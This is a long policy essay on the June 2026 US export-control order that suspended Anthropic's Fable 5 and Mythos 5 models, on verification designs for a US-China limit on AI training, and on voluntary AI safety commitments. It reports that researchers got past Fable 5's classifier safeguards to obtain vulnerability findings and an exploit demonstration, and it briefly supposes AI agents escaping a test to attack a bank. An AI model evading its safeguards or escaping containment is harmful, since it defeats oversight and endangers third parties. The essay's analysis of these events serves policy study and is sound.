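In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using two frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone worldwide. No federal statute lets an official halt a model because it is dangerous, and the government used export law instead. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of US export controls to regulate a particular frontier model.

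### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, which is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only a small group of partners could use Mythos 5, for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public and had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon got past some of these safeguards and had Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of the researchers' report.

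At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company, "until further notice", to get a license before exporting either model to any country or transferring it to any "foreign person", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The term covers people in the United States who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, with some exceptions, so the order also applied to many of Anthropic's employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

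Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, urged Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. On June 26, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 license requirement for Anthropic's foreign employees and for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He ended the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

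### Two accounts of the danger

Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public defense of the order, as Rozenshtein recounts. Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a serious bypass that could make a cyber weapon operable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export law only after the company refused.

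In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. According to S&P Global, he would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, but he said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. When members asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department.

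Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence, and that government and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before release. None had found a "universal" bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic doubted that any developer could make a model impossible to bypass, and said that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

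Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If so, taking Fable 5 offline took very little away from attackers. But these were Anthropic's own tests, and they don't fully resolve the government's concern, because a method that gets past a safeguard once may later be extended to get past more, and the model behind Fable's safeguards was much more dangerous than Haiku.

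Kessler's reference to CAISI is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". Officials may have thought that even strong safeguards were not enough for this model, but they published no assessment showing this. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often.

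Some observers suspected a political motive. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon over its refusal to allow unrestricted military use of its models, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the policy expert Dean Ball, who could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness. Ball found it absurd that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would bar Britons from using American models. The security researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product "as a munition in every press release".

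### The power over emerging technologies

Lutnick cited two legal powers, one over emerging technologies and one over military-intelligence uses (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The first comes from the Export Control Reform Act, 50 U.S.C. § 4817. Under that section, the president leads a process in which several departments identify emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The process must include a period for public comment. The Commerce Secretary then controls the technologies they identify, and can start at once by informing a company that it needs a license.

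Congress therefore allowed Commerce to act by letter, but apparently only for technologies that the process had already identified. Kessler told the committee that the order had skipped interagency review, as "is informed" letters can, but this doesn't show that anyone had identified these models, or similar ones, under § 4817. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already asked Lutnick about this in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The government could cite BIS's 2018 request for comments on a list of possible emerging technologies that included AI, but asking for comments on a whole field of research doesn't identify a technology within it.

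The statute also bars Commerce from using this power over material that sanctions law protects as "information or informational materials", a category that includes publications and films. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes this protection as a limit on sanctions law that the export regulations lack. That is generally true, but § 4817 excludes the protected material by cross-reference. To use this power, Commerce would therefore have to show that a model and its answers fall outside the category.

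Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets BIS require a license for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern about these services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide license requirement on those grounds.

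The government's best argument for such a broad order is that people can hide their nationality online, so a ban on Chinese and Russian users alone would be easy to evade. This would support a duty to verify customers' identities, but it does not explain why Anthropic also needed a license to serve a Canadian whose identity it had verified.

### Does a user receive the model?

Even if Commerce could control the models, it also had to show that letting a foreigner use them counts as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines exports to include sending an item out of the country and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call the second a "deemed export" because the law treats it as an export to the person's home country. Under the bureau's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release happens when a foreign person's inspection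 of an item reveals the technology or source code, or when someone passes it on in speech or writing.

Suppose a French engineer works at Anthropic's San Francisco office on a temporary visa. If she opens the files that contain a model's weights, she receives the technology itself, and Commerce has a good argument that this is an export to France. If she types a question into the chatbot at home, it goes to a server, which sends back only the answer and not the weights or source code. The same is true for a user in Paris.

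BIS had treated this kind of use, like the use of rented chips, as outside export law. It repeated its 2009 advice in opinions of 2011 and 2014, and Mayer Brown notes that all three were still on the agency's website in June 2026. In a 2016 rule, BIS also said that potential access to technology is not in itself a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

The government could reply that users can extract much of a model's ability through its answers. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard Law Review answers with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet the regulations expressly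 exclude object code from deemed exports.

The analogy works well for foreigners in the United States but less well for those abroad, because sending object code out of the country can still be an export. Even so, a user in Paris receives only answers, not the model in any form. Distillation takes a very large number of questions, so the risk of it gives Commerce a better case for limiting heavy users than for barring someone who asks one question.

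Rozenshtein suggests that the answers themselves might be the controlled item. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, so working instructions for a controlled hacking tool might qualify. This theory avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But it would cover only dangerous answers, while the order also covered recipes and tax advice. Lutnick's letter named the models but not the controlled items they could help someone develop.

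The regulations also exempt published technology and software, which creates a dilemma for the government. If using Fable 5 counted as receiving it, Anthropic had already given it to the public and the exemption might apply; if not, Anthropic had exported nothing. The dilemma does not arise for Mythos 5, which Anthropic never offered to the public.

The order's legal basis was therefore strongest where it covered Anthropic's own foreign researchers with access to the weights. Rozenshtein warned that barring them might exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem. Lutnick exempted the researchers on June 26, four days before he restored public access to Fable 5.

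### Controlling the weights instead

An earlier export control fit the law much better. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a classification, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. Under that rule, a company would have needed a license to copy such weights to a server in Dubai, but not to keep them in Virginia and answer questions from Dubai. Lutnick's letter required a license in both cases.

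A control on weights also targets the loss that is hardest to reverse, because nobody can recall weights once they have been copied. But 4E091 would not have addressed the danger officials described in June, which came from people using a model that stayed on Anthropic's servers.

Published weights were exempt from 4E091, partly because the regulations do not control published technology. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, adds the practical reason that nobody can contain a model's distribution once its weights are public. An awkward consequence of the exemption was that a developer would have needed a license to give its weights to one foreign company but not to publish them for everyone.

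Holland & Knight explains that BIS never enforced 4E091, its published control on model weights, and that the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips removed it, along with a related rule that covered some weights produced abroad. In June, 4E091 was still in the regulations, but the Commerce Department had chosen not to enforce it and acted through a private letter instead. Since November 19, the export regulations have had no classification specifically for frontier model weights, although BIS could still restrict them through end-use controls or another letter.

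### Could a court have stopped it?

Anthropic objected to the order but complied with it. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23, asking a federal court in Washington to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion, a legal software company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act.

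Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so the government could argue that the court had nothing left to decide. Legion also faced a more basic obstacle, because the statute exempts decisions made under it from the usual judicial review. A plaintiff can still argue that officials acted entirely outside their powers or violated the Constitution, but those claims are much harder to win than a claim that a decision was arbitrary or lacked evidence.

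This exemption is older than the current statute. In 1991, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on how agencies should work, called the same exemption in an earlier export law unnecessary and recommended repealing it. It thought courts could review export decisions as long as the process limited the burden on foreign policy and national security.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how ordinary judicial review can test the evidence behind a government decision. After labeling the company a supply chain risk in early 2026, the government had to submit the administrative record for that decision to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the record as "slim". No court is known to have examined the evidence behind the June order.

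### Binding power without a binding rule

The table applies the six questions for enforceable text to the letter of June 12.

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What legal force has the text? | Yes | It took effect on receipt, although Commerce's authority is open to dispute |
| Who is bound? | Partly | One company |
| What exactly must they do, above what threshold? | Partly | No foreign access without a license, but no test of which models are too dangerous |
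| How would a breach be detected? | Partly | Anyone could see that the models were offline, but only Anthropic's records could show whether a foreigner still had access |
| Who can impose what penalty, and with what staff? | Yes | BIS and federal prosecutors, with fines and prison terms |
| How easily can it be waived or withdrawn? | No | The Commerce Secretary could change it by private letter at any time |

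The letter therefore counts as enforceable text, and it worked faster than any AI statute has. Anthropic withdrew both models the same evening. But although the letter was binding, it did not create a binding rule for frontier developers. A rule sets out in advance what everyone in a class must do and what will happen if they don't. OpenAI could not have learned from Lutnick's letter whether its own next model would need a license.

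Anthropic could not have learned this in advance either. It had worked with the US government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before release, but there was no standard for the model to meet. According to Spencer Fane, when Lutnick lifted the controls, he again set no criteria for imposing them and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

An order against one company also does little to slow a race. For 18 days, Anthropic's customers could switch to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which gave competitors a chance to win them over. The order did not stop Anthropic from training new models, although it may have slowed research by shutting out foreign employees for two weeks. If Girnus is right that Anthropic's warnings about its own model helped cause the order, other developers have a reason to say less about what their models can do.

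Officials need some way to act against a danger that nobody foresaw. A fixed threshold would also let developers design models to fall just below it, as Nvidia did with its chips. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". But an emergency power can have limits. The FRONTIER Act would add a hearing, and Anthropic's draft bill would require a judge's approval. Even under existing law, BIS could publish technical criteria for models of concern. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a temporary export classification for newly controlled items.

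### Later releases

OpenAI's next model went through a less formal process. On June 26, the day Lutnick partly lifted the order against Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 at the government's request to only a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI described the limit as a short-term step, and Axios reports that the company considered such reviews unsustainable. No export order against OpenAI is known, but the company had just seen the government impose one on a developer that did not satisfy officials.

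Anthropic also had to make promises to get its models back. According to Lutnick's letter of June 30, it agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for model releases, and report malicious activity. It publicly offered to give officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. Breaking these promises carries no penalty of its own, but Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if Anthropic broke them. The promises therefore bind the company more than an ordinary pledge would, though their exact terms are secret.

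Lutnick said publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*. Less than a month earlier, President Trump's executive order on voluntary testing had ruled out mandatory licensing or preclearance for new models.

On September 1, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). It had divided access the same way in June, and no new export order is known to have followed the September release. Another developer may have received a letter privately, but an order as broad as June's would be hard to keep secret if it forced the developer to withdraw a model used by millions of people.

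## Binding measures between the United States and China

The June order bound one company, while export controls and release laws bind only the companies that one government can reach. To restrain both American and Chinese developers, Washington and Beijing would have to agree on a limit and each impose it on its own companies. By early December 2026, they had agreed to talk about the risks of AI, to set up a channel for incidents and, according to American officials, to keep humans involved in military decisions, but none of these agreements limits how either country develops AI.

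### The parts of a mutual limit

If both governments agreed that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, they would need a shared definition of what counts towards the total. Otherwise, a developer could leave out the computing power it spent producing training data. Even simpler terms are unsettled. Before the first official talks in September, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the two sides to try to agree on "what defines a frontier AI model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

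Each side would also have to declare how many advanced chips it has, where they are and which training runs are under way. Without this baseline, an inspector who found 5,000 chips in a warehouse could not tell whether they were a violation.

The agreement would then need a way to check the declarations and respond to violations. If the only response is to leave, a government with evidence of a small violation must either ignore it or end the agreement. Drafters can add intermediate steps, such as a right to demand an explanation and then to suspend chip shipments.

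States rarely accept limits on their security without a right to withdraw, but the notice period has to be long enough for the other side to react. About 49,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of their theoretical speed, could perform 10²⁶ operations in 60 days. A month's notice would expire about halfway through such a run, while six months would give the other side time to prepare.

### Three designs

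The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group, published a detailed proposal for a **cap on training compute**, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025). Under the proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. That is a twentieth of the compute used in the largest known Chinese run, so the cap would stop frontier training in both countries.

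A **joint testing standard** would let developers release powerful models only after agreed tests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that powerful models may be widely deployed only after someone has evaluated their risks to international security and judged them manageable. States would have to verify that developers follow the rule.

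A **duty to report serious incidents** is closest to what the two governments have discussed. Before the September summit, the US proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A Chinese expert quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommends narrower steps, including communication about incidents, exchanges on safety evaluation and joint exercises.

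| | Cap on training compute | Joint testing standard | Duty to report incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Chips, data centers and current training runs | Models already released | Almost none |
| How a rival could check | Chip counts, usage records and inspections | Test the released model itself | Compare reports with its own intelligence |
| Easiest evasion | Hidden chips | Keep the model inside the company | Stay silent |
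| Effect on the race | Large, if the cap is low enough | Moderate | Small |

The level of a cap on training compute determines which companies it restricts first. No released Chinese model had used more than 10²⁶ operations in training by October, so a cap at that level would restrict American companies immediately and Chinese companies only later. The US government would therefore probably want something in return for agreeing to it.

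A testing standard is easier to check, because each government can run the tests on models that the other country's developers have released. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025. But tests for dangerous knowledge of biology or hacking are sensitive, and developers who know the questions can train a model to pass. The standard would also miss models that companies use only internally.

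An incident report could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. A paper from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that a government could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation. If a swarm of American agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese bank, for example, the Chinese government would have to decide quickly whether the US government had ordered the attack.

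The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar duty in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorized incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. However, a government behind a deliberate attack could also report it as an accident. A report would be more convincing if it included information the other side could use, such as the addresses of computers to block.

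### Checking a cap on training

The first step is **counting chips**. Nvidia knows how many chips it has sold, and few factories can make the most advanced ones. But Washington cannot count Huawei's chips without Chinese declarations and access to the factories. Beijing would also have to declare smuggled chips, which would mean admitting to the trade. The 2025 median estimate from the Center for a New American Security was that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, nearly three times the 49,000 needed for the illegal run above. The baseline count could therefore be off by more chips than a violation would require.

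Chips can be located by timing their responses, but this works mainly when their owners keep them online. The method has not been tested against a determined state that owns the hardware.

**Monitoring large data centers** already works reasonably well from outside. Epoch AI estimates the size of major sites from satellite images and public documents. With servers and cooling, 49,000 H100s draw roughly 70 megawatts, which requires visible power and cooling equipment. A government could still hide the site inside a large industrial complex. A strict cap is much harder to check than a loose one, because a run just above the 10²⁴ cap needs only about 490 chips for 60 days and less than a megawatt, so it would fit in an ordinary commercial building.

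**Proving what a chip was used for** is the least developed step. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights they are processing. The developer would keep a record of each training run, including its data and code. An inspector would pick chips at random, ask which run each fingerprint came from, and repeat small parts of that run to see whether the result matched.

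With random sampling, inspectors don't have to examine every chip. If a fraction f of the declared chips takes part in an illegal run, the chance of finding at least one of them in a sample of n chips is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Suppose a country declares 2 million H100s and secretly uses 49,000 of them, or about 2.5%. A sample of 150 chips would include one of the 49,000 about 98% of the time. If the country spread the same run over a year, it would need only about 8,000 chips, and a single sample of 150 would include one of them 45% of the time. Six such inspections during the year would raise the chance of detection to about 97%.

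These figures hold only if the chips' records have not been falsified and the country has declared all its chips. Current hardware does not guarantee that the records are genuine. Nvidia's recent data-center chips can produce a signed statement about the state they are running in, a feature meant to protect cloud customers. *TEE.fail* (2025), by researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, showed that someone with physical access could undermine this protection with equipment costing less than $1,000. In an arms-control agreement, the party under suspicion would have physical access for years.

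Researchers have made more progress on checking trained models in use. *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) compares a model's answers with those of a trusted copy that uses the same random choices. This method could detect a compressed version of a model almost perfectly within 300 tokens, the short pieces of text that models produce. Inspectors might use a similar method to confirm that chips declared for serving users are doing that rather than training models. But it would not detect chips that a company left out of its declaration.

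Inspection conflicts with secrecy because repeating part of a training run requires access to the weights and data that both countries most want to protect from theft. One solution is a sealed, jointly built computer that reports only whether the records match, but neither side would trust it without examining every part.

**Intelligence** would be needed to find anything missing from the declarations. Satellites, intercepted messages and defectors can expose a hidden data center, and a training run involving hundreds of engineers has many potential whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent layers of verification. Three are personnel-based methods like these, and the others are security features inside chips and two kinds of monitoring device attached to them. They conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but that some of the technology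 still has to be built or tested against serious attacks.

### What it took to verify a missile ban

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how much intrusion two rivals once accepted. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Each side declared its missiles and their locations, and inspectors compared the lists with what they found at the bases. They then watched the two countries eliminate almost 2,700 missiles in three years. For ten years after that, inspectors could make a limited number of short-notice visits to former missile sites.

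Production was harder to check. The Soviet Union could still build the SS-25, an intercontinental missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. American inspectors therefore spent 13 years outside the gates of a Soviet factory in Votkinsk. They measured vehicles big enough to carry a banned missile and could X-ray missile containers. Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. Both sides also used satellites, and the treaty barred each from interfering with the other's.

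Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The two sides could discuss complaints in a commission set up by the treaty, but no one had the authority to rule on them. After five years of argument, the United States gave six months' notice and left in August 2019. American intelligence had detected what it considered a breach, but the United States had no good way to make Russia stop.

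The ban was also simpler to check than a cap on AI training would be. Any banned missile found after the deadline was proof of a violation, while an AI chip is lawful to own and can be used both to train an illegal model and to recommend videos. Inspectors stayed at Votkinsk for 13 years because they had to tell permitted missiles from banned ones that looked the same. They would face a similar problem in every large data center.

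### From the September summit to Shenzhen

The two countries had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between the delegations: the US sent technical experts, while China sent mostly political and foreign-policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached before the new dialogue. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

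Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue. Bessent said at the time that they would set up a protocol of best practices to keep nonstate actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). After Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua covered AI in one sentence, saying that the two teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues" (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

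The September summit produced the clearest text so far. The White House published the US version in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the US announcement of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", in which the two governments would discuss the technology's dangers and advantages. They also agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and were to meet again by November.

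The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, but China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Stan notes that the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) points out that it was also unclear what kind of notice each side would owe the other. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

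Bessent described a broader agenda in a speech in New York on November 10. In prepared remarks quoted by The Straits Times, he said the US expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The exchange would also cover keeping human judgment in command of the technology. Sharing methods does not oblige anyone to use them or to hold back a model that fails a test, though it resembles the beginnings of a joint testing standard.

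At the Shenzhen meeting on November 19, Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to China's account, published by Xinhua and carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The US had not yet released its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared.

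The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from an interview Trump gave NBC that day. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes him saying, "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails", and that "we didn't get into the definition". BigGo is a news aggregator, so the exact wording is uncertain. Its headline reports an agreement, but the quoted words express only a shared opinion. In Shenzhen, Trump also rejected "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

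On November 20, Bessent told CNBC about an agreement on military AI. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A defense system that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would violate the first version but perhaps not the second.

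VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks contained the military agreement, so its public wording comes from Bessent. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A human who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds might satisfy either version.

The table applies the six questions for enforceable text to the September agreement and the Shenzhen statements together.

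| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What legal force has the text? | No | Separate government statements and interviews, with no published treaty or joint text |
| Who is bound? | No | Two governments, for as long as they wish, and no developer |
| What exactly must they do, above what threshold? | No | Exchange views and set up a channel, with no definition of an incident, a guardrail or a major military action |
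| How would a breach be detected? | No | Each side has only the other's word |
| Who can impose what penalty, and with what staff? | No | No penalty or enforcer |
| How easily can it be waived or withdrawn? | No | Either government can stop taking part at once |

The incident channel could still become useful quickly, because both countries want to avoid an accidental conflict and neither gives up an advantage by using it. The governments could define an incident, set a deadline and name contacts without first working out how to monitor chips. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, likewise argues for practical cooperation alongside competition.

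### Can chip controls buy restraint?

A cap or a testing standard would burden both sides more than an incident channel, so negotiators would need something to trade, and American chip controls are an obvious candidate. In an NCAFP essay collection (2026), Su Liuqiang of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies lists looser high-tech export controls among Beijing's hopes for the May summit. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) also describes China as wanting to forestall new controls and gain time. If Beijing wants chips, Washington could offer them in return for verified limits on how Chinese developers use them.

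The case against such a bargain is that China could end its restraint in a day but would keep the chips for years. If the agreement failed, a Chinese developer with more chips would also be closer to the American frontier, leaving US companies less time to be careful. Bessent defends the American lead as protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and he treats the military understanding as separate from the competition over chips.

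Washington could reduce the risk by offering rented capacity instead of hardware. Under the November rule, for example, BIS could license a Chinese developer's use of 50,000 H100s in a Malaysian data center on condition that inspectors could check the training records. If the developer broke the condition, the operator could cut off access the same day. Washington would like this arrangement because China's AI industry would depend on American permission, and Beijing may dislike it for the same reason.

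Good verification would also weaken the objection to selling chips. If inspectors could reliably enforce a cap, additional chips would let a Chinese developer serve more customers but not train a more dangerous model. Inspectors currently cannot do this, so lifting export controls in exchange for a promise would remove much of the pressure on China before anyone could check whether it was keeping that promise.

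Washington has already traded some export controls for benefits other than restraint on AI. It relaxed the controls on the H20 and H200 in return for money and suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of the trade truce. Each such concession leaves it less to offer in exchange for restraint on AI. The H200 seems to have little bargaining value anyway, because Beijing has kept most H200s out and Bessent speaks of a "paucity of orders".

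Beijing has not publicly offered to limit its AI developers in return for chips. It presents American export controls as an unfair barrier that Washington should remove. Chinese participants in a dialogue organized by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026) described their country's rare-earth restrictions as a reciprocal response to those controls. The Communist Party's newspaper has called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation while warning against an "AI Iron Curtain" (Tian, *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says*).

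China may want restraint from the United States more than it wants chips. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told ThePrint that Chinese officials have expressed concern that Washington doesn't regulate the most advanced American models enough. A federal law like the FRONTIER Act would address this concern without requiring the United States to give up any export control, and American negotiators could ask Beijing to match the duty it imposes.

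### The truce and the Miami meeting

For now, the trade truce ties chip controls to minerals and tariffs, not to AI safety. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China agreed in the original deal to effectively eliminate its controls on rare earths and end its retaliation against American chip companies. The truce gives Washington a reason to hold back new chip controls, but it has not stopped them, as the November rule shows.

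The two countries created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment in May to manage disputes. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* suggests that such bodies could discourage either side from arbitrarily breaking the truce, even if they don't create trust. Ng reports that the Board of Trade first met on November 13. BIS issued its rule on remote access three days later. China's suspension of its minerals export ban was due to end later that month, so Beijing could retaliate by letting it lapse.

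The truce runs until January 10, 2027. BigGo Finance reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to maintain it, but AsiaOne expected its future to depend on their next meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Both accounts could be true if the leaders agreed to observe the truce until January without deciding what would follow.

Congress may reduce what Trump can offer in Miami. If it passes the AI Overwatch Act with the annual defense bill, then for at least 18 months Trump could not trade Blackwell-level chips for tariff cuts or minerals, but he also could not trade them for limits on AI.

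## Which declared commitments became enforceable text

Companies and the White House have made more written commitments than Washington and Beijing have. Between 2023 and early December 2026, AI developers made four main sets of public promises about dangerous models, and President Trump signed an executive order inviting them to let the government test their models. None of these texts lets an authority punish a developer for breaking it. Some promises became enforceable, but only where California or the European Union wrote similar duties into law.

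The table answers the six questions as they apply to companies.

| Declaration or measure | Legal force | Who is bound | Exact duty | Detection | Penalty | Hard to undo | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Announced |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Announced; some laws now require safety frameworks |
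| Executive order of June 2, 2026 | No | No | No | No | No | No | In force for agencies, optional for developers |
| Framework under that order | No | No | Secret | Secret | No | No | Finished in August, no public text |
| Embedded-evaluator pledge, September 2026 | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Announced |
| White House accord, September 29, 2026 | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Announced; first milestones due December 31 |
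| EU code of practice, with the AI Act behind it | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Act enforceable since August 2026 |
| Remote-access rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | In force since November 19 |
| US-China dialogue | No | No | No | No | No | No | Announced |
| State audit law (Illinois) | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Adopted; audits begin in 2028 |

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

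In July 2023, seven American developers agreed to eight commitments at the White House, including testing models before release, protecting their weights and reporting publicly on their abilities and limits. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in 2024. Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies only "intend these voluntary commitments to remain in effect" until regulations cover substantially the same issues, so a company could abandon them without breaking the law.

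The Biden administration meant to follow up with binding rules. In its fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, it promised an executive order and bipartisan legislation. The order came in October 2023, but Trump revoked it less than 15 months later. Congress never passed the legislation.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The method can't distinguish a company that does nothing from one that acts without disclosing it. This matters most for security, where secrecy is often sensible. The scores are better evidence of whether companies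 kept their promises to publish, because failing to publish breaks those promises.

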